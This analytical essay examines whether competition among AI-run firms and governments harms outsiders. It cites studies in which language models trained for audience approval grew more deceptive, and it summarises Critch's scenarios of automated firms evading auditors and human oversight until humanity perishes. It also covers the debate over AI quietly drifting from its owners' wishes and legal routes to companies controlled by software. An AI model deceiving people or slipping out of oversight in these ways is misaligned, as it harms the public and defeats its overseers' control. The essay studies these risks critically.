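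Each market had six sellers, five buyers and five outsiders, and lasted 24 rounds. A product was worth 50 to its buyer. Sellers could offer a harmful version that cost them nothing to make but took 60 from an outsider, or a harmless version that cost 10. Of the products buyers bought, 44 percent were harmless, and this share stayed fairly stable. If everyone had cared only about their own money, buyers would have bought only the harmful version. Buyers paid about 5 more for the harmless version by the end, so they and the sellers each bore roughly half of its extra cost.

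In markets with eight sellers instead of six, prices fell and the share of harmless products rose to 54 percent. The increase was not statistically significant, but the result does not support the idea that more competition crowds out concern for others. When buyers had to pay a small fee to learn which products were harmful, they paid it only 42 percent of the time, and the harmless share was about 40 percent. FORRT's database of replications lists one successful replication of *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, in 2019, by a team that included Bartling.

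Competition in the experiment was gentler than in the cost example. Sellers kept their starting money even if they sold nothing, and none could go bankrupt. They could also absorb part of the extra cost because prices stayed above the cost of production. If competition had removed that margin, buyers would have paid the full extra cost of 10. The published study also found that harmful products were much more common in Chinese markets than in Swiss ones, although people in the two countries showed similar concern for others when making choices outside the market. In both countries, buyers showed less concern than people making comparable choices on their own.

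### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

AI agents might lose such scruples through training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the sales test, a model wrote pairs of pitches for 1,024 electronic products from their Amazon descriptions. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty shoppers with different personalities, who chose between the pitches, and the researchers trained the model on the winners. They did the same with campaign statements for simulated voters and news posts for simulated social media users.

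The researchers told the models to stay truthful. They then had GPT-4o compare messages about new products, candidates and events with the original information and flag false or misleading claims. One trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention the material. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

The table shows results for a training method in which the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The gain is how far each model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50 percent.

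| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Deceptive before training | Deceptive after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, most clearly for Qwen on social media, where it nearly tripled. Some of the other results are weaker than they sound. El and Zou report a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing for Llama, but that is a change from about 23 to 27 pitches out of 1,024. In two of their three measurements, the rate was the same before and after training. They also highlight a 4.9-point gain in votes alongside a 22.3 percent rise in disinformation, but the gain comes from Llama and the rise from Qwen.

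The researchers repeated the experiment with an audience defined by traits such as age, education and income. This time the increase in Llama's deceptive sales pitches was clearer, from 2.4 to 3.6 percent, and both models used more populist rhetoric. But election disinformation did not change on average, and the models encouraged unsafe behaviour slightly less.

It is also unclear how much the deception helped the models win. Qwen became more deceptive in sales while gaining almost no customers. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 56 percent of 925 comparisons, but this does not show that false claims persuaded them. The experiment suggests that training for popularity can make small models less truthful, though the effect varies greatly with the task and the audience.

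A shopper misled by a false pitch is a party to the sale, so the harm is not strictly an externality. Election disinformation is closer to one, because people who never saw the message also have to live with the election result. Real customers can check claims and return faulty products, which sellers who want repeat business have to take into account, but the simulated shoppers could do neither.

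### Reputation, cleaner technology and law

Competition may do less damage than the cost example suggests, partly because customers can punish dishonest sellers. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) found that in a simulated online market, reputation scores combined with warranties kept deception by AI sellers near zero, even when rising fees or debts threatened them. A price war partly undermined this protection, so strong pressure to cut prices may be more dangerous than financial trouble alone.

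*MemeEconomy* (2026) similarly found that AI agents investing in internet memes earned more overall if they behaved ethically. But penalties did not deter the others, which still chose harmful content at high rates in the rounds after moderators had removed some.

Reputation is less useful to outsiders, because they aren't customers and can't take their business elsewhere. Results from the laboratory market suggest that many customers care about outsiders, but fewer will pay to find out which products harm them.

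Competition also spreads cleaner technology when it is cheaper. If someone invented a harmless process that cost 94 per unit, the ten firms would adopt it as quickly as they adopted the harmful one. A charge on harm gives firms a reason to look for such a process.

Law has probably done more for outsiders. According to *Long-Run Environmental Accounting in the U.S. Economy*, air pollution damage fell from about 30 percent of US output after the Second World War to less than 10 percent in 2016. Subtracting this damage from output lowers the economy's growth rate before the Clean Air Act of 1970 and raises it afterward. Law was not the only cause, since many households had already replaced coal with cleaner fuels, but damage fell while firms kept competing. The inspection results also suggest that outsiders can be protected while firms compete, because nearby rivals had almost no effect on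 the cars that were harder to pass dishonestly.

Competition is most likely to harm outsiders where the harm is new, hard to see or outside the reach of the law. AI firms could create such harms faster than governments have usually responded to pollution. The Clean Air Act was passed long after smoke became a problem, and the voters who wanted it were also workers and taxpayers whom the state needed.

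### Could AI agents bargain for the people affected?

Coase's approach might work faster than legislation. If rights are clear and bargaining costs little, the firm and the people it harms can reach an efficient agreement. In the cost example, suppose outsiders have a legal right to refuse the harmful process. The firm would have to pay them at least 20 per unit to save 5, so it would keep the old, harmless process. If the firm instead had the right to use the harmful process, the outsiders could pay it 6 per unit not to and still be 14 better off. The firm uses the harmless process in both cases, but in the second case the outsiders pay for it.

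Such bargains are rare when harm is spread over many people. If the 20 of harm falls on a thousand households, each loses only 0.02 per unit, which may not justify the time and legal fees. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, proposed in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) that personal AI agents could make these negotiations cheap enough to be practical. An agent could use its owner's preferences to find others with the same complaint and negotiate payment from the firm. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) notes that some economists call the possibility of very cheap, tailor-made agreements a "Coasean Singularity".

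Negotiations can fail even when they cost little. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) gives the example of a seller's agent that offers a discount only after three refusals and a buyer's agent that walks away after two, so they never reach an agreement even if one would benefit both sides. Hadfield and Koh point out that people may also gain an advantage by choosing agents that are less eager to settle. If everyone does this, many worthwhile deals will not be made.

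If the households have to pay the firm to stop polluting, they may also free-ride, as companies might on safety audits. An AI agent that serves its owner well could refuse to contribute. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a similar problem among firms. When a firm replaces its staff with AI, rival firms also lose sales because the laid-off workers have less to spend. Workers who keep their jobs at the rival firms have no grounds for bargaining with the firm that automated. The firms could promise one another to automate less, but each would profit by breaking its promise, even if negotiating were free. An enforceable contract would stop the firms that signed from doing so, but a firm could still do best by not signing while the others held back.

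The most serious problem is that some people could have little to bargain with. Suppose a firm has the right to pollute and saves 5 per unit by using a harmful process. If the affected households can together afford to pay only 3 per unit, the firm will use that process, however good their AI agents are at negotiating. People who have lost their wages may also be unable to bargain by withholding their labour.

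A legal right to refuse would give the households something valuable to sell, but a family that cannot pay this month's rent may sell it cheaply. If the households were desperate enough to accept 4 per unit, the firm would buy their permission and still save 1. The harm would be the same as before, and the households would have received a fifth of what they would demand if they could afford to wait. A government could prevent this by forbidding the sale of permission or by setting a minimum price for it, which would work much like Pigou's tax. AI agents could then help people detect harm and collect what the firms owed them, but only while the state enforced people's rights.

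## A network of automated firms that no longer needs people

People can bargain with a firm only if they have something it needs. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch imagines firms that buy everything they need from each other, which leaves people with nothing to offer. He calls this network a production web, and none of its firms sets out to harm anyone.

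### How the production web forms

The story runs in five steps:

1. Rival software companies sell "management assistants" that study a firm's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them.
2. Firms that make little use of the software fall behind, so nearly every firm adopts it.
3. Mostly automated firms close deals faster, so they trade more and more with each other. Companies in materials, property, construction and utilities, along with factories that can build almost anything, come to supply all of one another's needs. Robots and software replace nearly all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
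4. Human oversight fails. Banks are too slow for the firms, which switch to digital currencies and leave auditors without a paper trail. Even board members cannot tell whether the firms are serving people or only keeping them content.
5. People realise too late that the firms' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then the firms are well defended and supply people's basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out, because people need them and machines do not.

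Until the last step, people have plenty of very cheap goods. The low prices weaken a legal remedy, because the main test in American competition law is whether a company harms consumers, and these firms appear to help them.

### The same ending by different routes

Critch tells the story four times with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the firms, so other countries relax their rules too. People who want to shut the firms down find that doing so would take a civil war.

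The fastest version takes little more than a year. A company releases free software for building programs that negotiate business deals and take a cut of the profits. By day 150, these programs have deals with almost every major company. They build free houses and give some homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation. Three of the programs then start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. They agree to divide the planet to avoid a fight. This agreement is a coalition, since each program keeps to its own territory only if the others do. The other versions reach the same ending without a coalition.

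Critch calls what the versions have in common a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to play out the same way whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the rest keep walking and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times. Someone who wants to keep one member of the group away from the restaurant may find it easier to change everyone's plans than to divert that person alone.

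Competition keeps the production web going, so Critch concludes that people need to reduce the competitive pressure as well as align individual AI systems. He adds that some processes of this kind are good, such as a market in which companies compete to provide better regulation.

The four versions cannot show that the process is robust, because Critch wrote all of them and gave them the same ending. One reader objected that they assume firms always make the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers may object to automation. Regulators also fall behind in every version, though in different ways.

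### The ascended economy and later versions

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described a similar future in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families and its chief executive wants a yacht. The company replaces all of them with software and robots, each time to raise profits. Eventually an automated fund owns the company, and the batteries power trucks that carry raw materials for other automated companies. Such an economy could grow enormously without serving any human purpose.

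Alexander reduces the idea to two companies. One turns steel into mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. If each accepts the other's product as payment, both could expand without any other customer.

He then argues against his own story. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones had to sell to those companies, so every chain of customers should end with a person. Every chain of owners should also end with a person. He thinks a loop of companies that serves no one could form only by accident, because nobody would gain from paying for it.

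A long chain of companies could drift from its original purpose by accident if each company serves the next slightly badly. If each of a hundred links preserved 99 percent of the purpose passed to it, only about 37 percent of the original would remain. But customers can stop paying a supplier that serves them badly, which should correct many errors before they accumulate.

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) retell the production web story with a less certain ending. By imitating human executives, each firm's software has learned to pursue a mix of profit, size, market share and status. When resources run short, people have to decide when and how to shut the firms down. Even the best outcome brings decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. They compare people's dependence on the firms to that of ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest other food and end up guarding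 the trees.

In a story from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), robots gain legal rights and come to outnumber people as both customers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing crops on it, and most of the remaining people starve. This version explains who buys the output and why governments do not help, but it assumes that many countries give robots the right to earn money and take part in politics.

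### Where an obedient firm would go wrong

Several readers of Critch's essay thought its disasters came from ordinary misalignment, and Paul Christiano argued this at length in the comments. He said that a firm whose AI served its shareholders would also automate, trade with other fast firms and produce as efficiently as it could. He asked at what point such a firm would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. If food or oxygen ran short, he thought, its AI should work as hard to secure them for the owners as it did to secure electricity for the factories, and it should warn the board if it saw disaster coming.

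Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition gradually reduces it. At first, an automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that its plans match what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without holding them. The AI might warn that its decisions will then match the directors' wishes less closely, but the directors tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, and competition law may make one harder to reach.

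Christiano replied that an AI which keeps its owners content while drifting away from what they really want is a central example of misalignment. Another reader suggested that the two disagreed about how hard the checks would be. The AI might start out only slightly misaligned if a small team could do a check in a couple of days, but Christiano's description would fit better if each check took a large part of the effort of training the AI.

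Critch also argued that firms with no goal except acquiring more would outcompete those with other goals. Christiano thought this would happen too slowly to matter. He gave the example of someone who saves 95 percent of their income in an economy where the average is 99 percent. He estimated that this person's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. A simple compounding calculation gives a loss closer to a third, which would leave the person almost 7,000 times richer. But few people save close to 95 percent of their income, and the share held by those who spend most of it would fall much faster.

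Critch's other answer may mean the story needs a coalition after all. He suggested that the production side of each firm or country would cooperate well with its counterparts elsewhere, because simple goals are easier to bargain over than complex human values. Christiano asked for a concrete example. If American widget makers freely shared their methods with Chinese rivals, they would do worse than firms that charged for them, so competition would not favour the sharers. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, but this does not explain why their owners would lose.

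Christiano's objection seems right about shareholders. They would lose out only if their AI drifted from their wishes or they kept giving up control. People who own no shares are less safe, because a firm that follows its owners' wishes could still drain a river that those owners do not drink from. Oxygen is a poor example of this danger, since shareholders breathe the same air as everyone else.

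### Who would buy the output

If people lose their incomes, automated firms lose most of their human customers. Imas asks in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* whether the economy would then shrink. He imagines an island with 100 workers and 10 owners, where each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. Once machines do all the work, the workers earn nothing, so the islanders buy 200 items a day although the machines could produce 10,000. In a more detailed example, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 5 percent and output drops by nearly half.

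Imas thinks such a collapse is unlikely. The owners would have to run out of new things to want, their savings would have to go uninvested, and governments would have to do nothing to restore people's incomes.

Firms can also be each other's customers. Korinek says it is a fallacy that an economy needs people to provide demand, because in his model, machines that own the land use everything they produce. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) similarly finds that demand in an economy without people would consist mainly of firms' investment. But it leaves open whether firms that each maximised their own growth would also maximise the whole economy's growth.

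Economic statistics might hide such a change. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that measured output could soar as AI agents trade, write code and file lawsuits, while the amount left for people shrinks. If output rises from 100 to 300 but the agents' own use of it rises from 20 to 240, the amount left for human consumption and new investment falls from 80 to 60. The paper predicts that an economy like this will end in a sudden crash, when connected agents fail together, rather than in the slow depletion that Critch describes. It also describes a stable alternative in which output grows fast enough to cover the agents' costs and greatly increase human consumption.

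Korinek's model shows that a machine economy could sustain itself, but not that a human-owned economy would turn into one. For that to happen, machines would first have to gain control of the profits or the land. As long as profits reach human owners who can spend them, firms have a reason to make things those owners want.

### Why people might not stop it in time

Ryan Greenblatt doubts that people would still be failing to coordinate by the time industry was literally boiling the oceans. A commenter on Critch's essay was similarly confident that people would coordinate. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China account for a large part of the world economy, and the leading powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries over much smaller threats. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would learn that they were about to die along with everyone else. The commenter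 thought the problem was more like avoiding nuclear war than limiting climate change, because only a handful of leaders would need to agree.

Critch replied that each loss of control might be too subtle to bring the leaders together. In 2021, he estimated at least a 10 percent chance that rival cultures would keep relaxing control over their technology until humanity died out this century. He estimated at most about a 3 percent chance that a single power would take over the world.

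How much warning people would get depends on the resource. Burning all known fossil fuel reserves would use up only a few percent of the oxygen in the air, so people would see a shortage coming long before anyone suffocated. Groundwater and farmland could run short much sooner, but probably in some regions before others, which would give people elsewhere time to act.

Critch and Russell cite the flash crash of 2010, when interactions among many companies' trading algorithms wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. People intervened and undid the damage, but Critch and Russell warn that this may not always be possible as AI becomes more powerful and widespread.

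*Why do we need social singularity?* identifies several social mechanisms that scenarios of gradual decline tend to leave out. It criticises the account by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, but much of the criticism also applies to Critch's. These scenarios include many feedback loops that make things worse and hardly any that slow the decline.

One missing mechanism is that people act on what they expect. Depositors who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to take over the economy might force governments to restrict it long before it could do so. The critique calls such a reaction a "social singularity" if it is strong enough to redirect the technology.

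Displaced workers can also organise. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded limits on AI during their 2023 strike. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the Luddites were. Countries will probably also adopt AI at different speeds because their laws and institutions differ, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

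These mechanisms make a smooth slide into disaster less plausible, but they could also help the automated firms. People whose livelihoods depend on AI might form a political bloc to defend it, and the free houses in Critch's fastest version would probably win that bloc many supporters. By the critique's own account, machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect, and a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. The critique doesn't estimate how strong any of the mechanisms would be, so it is better evidence that there would be conflict than that people would win.

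### Shops that AI already runs

The closest real counterparts to the management software in step 1 are AI agents that run a few small businesses. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run, put an agent called Luna in charge of a San Francisco shop. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human staff greet customers and restock the shelves. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes the agent as effectively the shop's chief executive.

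Luna has fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. But *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent had written the relevant policy, then forgotten it and needed a reminder. *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) relays a September account that describes the shop as empty and rapidly losing money.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has also struggled. Its AI manager, Mona, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). When Mona suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

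Anthropic had better results with a 2025 experiment in which its agent Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. At first Claudius sold products at a loss and told customers to send money to a payment account that didn't exist. VendingMarketWatch's *Can AI run a successful vending business?* quotes Anthropic as saying it "would not hire Claudius" to run a vending business.

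The business became profitable with newer models, better software and more locations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. People could still manipulate the agent, and Anthropic says the gap between capable and completely robust "remains wide". Those models are now more than a year old, so the best current agents could probably do better.

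Andon Labs is now offering its system to other businesses, and *AI로 카페·마켓 굴려본 안돈 랩스, '파이온' 대기자 모집* (유, 2026) reports that it has opened a waiting list. This is a small version of the story's first step, but the trials provide no evidence of the competitive pressure in step 2, because Mona poses little competitive threat to a café with a human manager.

Step 3, in which automated firms trade with each other, can be compared with experiments on markets of AI agents. Chiu and colleagues' freelance agents competed for work, and Fish and colleagues' pricing agents set prices, without people directing each decision. But none of these agents had to obtain steel, electricity or spare parts from the others, so the experiments did not test whether a group of automated firms could supply all its own needs.

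The loss of oversight in step 4 has not happened in the shops, partly because people still handle the goods. Mona's baristas displayed its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame", including some of the 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes it had ordered for fresh sandwiches. If an automated warehouse bought from an automated farm, no workers would be there to notice mistaken orders, so the owners would have to find them in the accounts or pay someone to inspect the deliveries.

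## Governments competing to host AI-run firms

If the owners of an automated warehouse don't inspect its deliveries, a government could order them to. Premise 5 is that human institutions fail to intervene like this in time. They may fail because governments compete to host firms, as in one version of Critch's production web story.

### A game between two countries

Suppose two countries, A and B, host equally valuable AI-run firms, and each chooses strict or loose rules. If both choose strict rules, each gets a payoff of 3. Loose rules reduce the payoff of the country that adopts them by 1 because of the harm they cause. If only one country adopts loose rules, firms worth 2 move there from the other. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

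| | B is strict | B is loose |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is loose | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Loosening its rules raises A's payoff from 3 to 4 if B is strict, and from 1 to 2 if B is loose. B is in the same position, so both loosen and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both stayed strict. This is a race to the bottom, and the countries, like the ten parcel firms, can reach it without any agreement.

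A country gains from loosening its rules only if the firms it attracts are worth more than the harm loosening does at home. Suppose each country requires every firm that sells to its customers to follow its rules, wherever the firm is based. Firms would then gain much less by moving, so perhaps only 0.5 worth of firms would move. A country that loosened alone would get 2.5 instead of 3, so strict rules would be stable. A penalty of more than 1 for loosening would also make strict rules stable. But if some of the harm falls abroad, a country has even more reason to loosen.

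### The dispute over Delaware

American states have used company law to compete for incorporations for more than a century. A company can incorporate in any state, and that state's law governs relations among its managers, directors and shareholders wherever it does business. Many large companies chose New Jersey until 1913, when Governor Woodrow Wilson signed seven laws against monopolies. Companies then turned to Delaware. New Jersey repealed most of the laws a few years later but did not win them back.

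William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in 1974 that Delaware was leading a "race for the bottom". Managers choose where a company incorporates, so a state that wants incorporation fees will favour them over shareholders. Cary proposed federal minimum standards. The law professor Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that competition would lead states to improve their laws. If managers chose a state with bad law, investors would offer less for the shares, and a bidder could buy the company cheaply and replace the managers.

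According to LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), most academics came to side with Winter. The evidence is mixed. Robert Daines found that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere between 1981 and 1996, but Guhan Subramanian found that in the 1990s this held only for small companies, and only until 1996. A recent episode looks more like Cary's account. After a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package in 2024, Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas. The next year, Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with controlling owners.

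Even if Winter is right, share prices protect only investors. A law that made it cheaper for companies to harm their neighbours would raise share prices, so a race to the top for investors could still be bad for everyone else.

### Taxes, pollution and the California effect

Competition has lowered corporate tax rates. Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2008) studied 21 rich countries and found that they cut their rates in response to cuts elsewhere. The average rate fell from nearly 50 percent in the early 1980s to under 35 percent around the turn of the century. But corporate tax revenue did not collapse, partly because governments also removed deductions.

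In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent for large multinationals. If one country charges less, others can collect the difference, so undercutting them attracts fewer firms. This kind of change makes strict rules stable in the two-country game. But the agreement is vulnerable to a powerful country that refuses to take part. In 2025 the other G7 governments agreed to exempt American companies from important parts of the system after the United States threatened to retaliate.

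Evidence on pollution gives less support to a race to the bottom. Firms respond to strict rules. Michael Greenstone (2002) estimated that American counties under tighter air pollution rules lost about 590,000 jobs over 15 years compared with other counties. But David Konisky (2007) found that states tightened as well as loosened their environmental enforcement in response to that of rival states.

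In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how large markets can raise standards elsewhere, which he called the California effect. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers met them to avoid losing so many customers. In 1990 Congress raised national standards towards California's. German carmakers that already built cleaner cars for America also supported stricter rules in Europe, where their rivals would have to catch up.

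California's rules applied to every car sold there, so a carmaker could not escape them by moving its factory. But a company needs only a Delaware charter to be governed by Delaware's corporate law, and it can do business anywhere. Competition to host AI-run firms could follow either pattern. A country can test the safety of their products, but it may struggle to find out how a foreign firm makes its decisions or whether it employs any people.

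### A company with no human members

Some AI systems might be able to run companies that no human owns. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out a way to do this under American laws on limited liability companies (LLCs), whose owners are called members:

1. A person founds an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The LLC adopts an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever a piece of software decides.
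3. The founder transfers the software and any equipment it needs to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, so the LLC has no members.

The company can still own property, sign contracts and go to court. The software would not need to be very intelligent, since the founder could arrange for a lawyer to defend the company against lawsuits.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer objected that courts would not let an LLC continue after its last member had left. Bayern's answer is to create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. He adds that the method needs to work in only one state, because other states would almost certainly recognise the company.

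Bayern has written that legislatures could easily amend their laws if they disliked letting software control companies. LoPucki thinks competition for company charters makes such a change practically impossible. A state that banned software control would lose fees and achieve little, because founders would buy their charters elsewhere. He fears that software-controlled companies would do best in crime, since nobody can imprison software.

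Enforcing a ban would also be difficult, because governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. LoPucki filed a 2016 annual report for a Delaware corporation without naming a director, and the state still listed it in good standing. He also cites an experiment in which researchers asked 3,773 incorporation services in 181 countries for anonymous companies. Almost half did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent required no identity documents.

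LoPucki was too pessimistic about whether reform could pass. He cited an estimate that a bill requiring companies to disclose their real owners had a 1 percent chance of passing, but Congress enacted a similar law in 2021. His doubts that reform would last were more accurate, because in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from the disclosure requirement.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) points out that states can dissolve the companies they create, which gives them a way to shut down a company run by AI. This works if officials know which companies to dissolve and the software has not already set up others abroad. A country could also stop such companies from opening bank accounts or selling to its residents, wherever they were chartered. LoPucki's argument is therefore stronger against a single state than against a large country that controls access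 to its market.

### State bans and Delaware's experiment

No AI system has legal personhood so far, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), and some US states have tried to keep it that way. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts twelve states with bills that deny AI personhood, consciousness or both. Four of the bills have become law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed such a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and that Utah's law is being challenged in court. A Kentucky proposal would also prevent people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability, according to James (2026) in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

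These bans may not block Bayern's route, because the legal person is the LLC, not the software. Ohio's bill would also deny AI systems legal rights as managers or property owners, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*. But Ohio would still have to decide whether to recognise an AI-run company from another state.

The four states with bans have little revenue to lose, because none of them is a major seller of company charters. Delaware, by contrast, collects more than $2 billion a year in taxes and fees on companies, about a third of the state's revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware.

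A June 2026 draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the artificial intelligence company, a new kind of business managed by an AI agent. Its single owner would generally not be liable for its debts. A committee that includes the attorney general and the chief justice would decide which companies could join a 30-month trial. The committee could exempt participants from some state rules, but not from criminal or consumer protection laws.

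In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue for the plan on the grounds that AI-run businesses will otherwise move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. A country that loosens its rules because it expects others to do so reasons the same way. Both have an interest in the outcome. John Nay's company leads the project with the state, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is the official who would chair the committee. She has called the possible new entity "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues".

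The draft is still stricter than Bayern's method. An AIC must have an owner, and the owner can't be another AIC, which rules out a pair of AICs that own each other. The applicant must also be able to shut the agent down. But the committee's decisions would not be open to review under the state's usual administrative law, and Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that many records would be exempt from freedom of information requests.

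Requiring each company to hold enough money to cover the harm it causes could also be inadequate if the AIC became permanent. In a paper summarised by Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca argues that AI entities are so cheap to create that owners could split a business among many of them, each with very little capital. In *The Rights Monster* (2026), Hoel and Aguirre oppose AI personhood altogether and think it would be disastrous.

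Legislators had not introduced the bill by mid-November 2026, but supporters expect to introduce it in 2027. If other states respond by allowing AI companies with fewer safeguards, that would be good evidence for LoPucki's view.

### Which way AI rules are moving

Rules for the largest AI developers are getting stricter in several American states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes an Illinois law that adds annual independent audits from 2028. A developer can't easily escape these laws by moving its headquarters, because it would still want customers in those states. This looks more like Vogel's California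 effect than a race to the bottom.

These laws are mainly about catastrophic accidents and misuse, so they would do little for workers whose employers replace them with AI. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes a bill that is closer to the competition argument, the "No Robo Bosses Act". It would forbid employers to discipline or fire someone based solely on an automated decision, which could affect AI managers like the one in the San Francisco shop. It would still let a firm replace its staff with AI as long as a person took part in the decision. The bill was waiting for the governor's decision in mid-September, and he had vetoed an earlier version in 2025.

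The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI laws until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. States have kept regulating AI anyway. Associated Press' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports new limits on companion chatbots in New York. A national law could end competition among the states, as Cary wanted for company law, but banning state rules without replacing them would leave the whole country with loose rules.

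In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, partly because technical standards were not ready and partly out of concern for European competitiveness. A delay is a much smaller step than abandoning the rules. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reports a political agreement on changes that would simplify parts of the Act.

Governments also compete for data centres with tax breaks. *Cloudy with a Loss of Spending Control* (2025), by the subsidy watchdog Good Jobs First, found that at least ten American states were each losing more than $100 million a year to them. If AI replaces a lot of human work, governments will depend more on tax revenue from AI firms, and these tax breaks would give up some of that revenue in advance.

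Agreement between the United States and China would remove one of the main excuses for loosening rules. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two countries had announced a dialogue on AI. In November, President Trump said, without giving details, that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Without specific rules or a penalty for breaking them, the talks do not yet change either country's payoffs.

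### States that live on income from machines

Governments may also become less willing to protect people they no longer need. Kulveit and colleagues apply this worry to police and soldiers as well as taxpayers. Security forces can refuse to fire on a crowd, so even dictators have to keep some people on their side. AI could replace taxpayers and security forces at the same time.

Kulveit and his co-authors compare a government funded by AI-run firms to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and has less need to tax its people. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should tax AI before they lose their reason to care about citizens. But its claim that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong. Citizens of both countries are fairly well off by world standards.

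Oil wealth seems to threaten people's political power more consistently than their standard of living. Using data on 113 countries, Michael Ross (2001) found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) compared each country with its own past and found no general tendency for oil to harm democracy. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) may explain the disagreement. They found that oil began to hinder democracy only around the late 1970s, after many governments had taken control of oil profits away from foreign companies.

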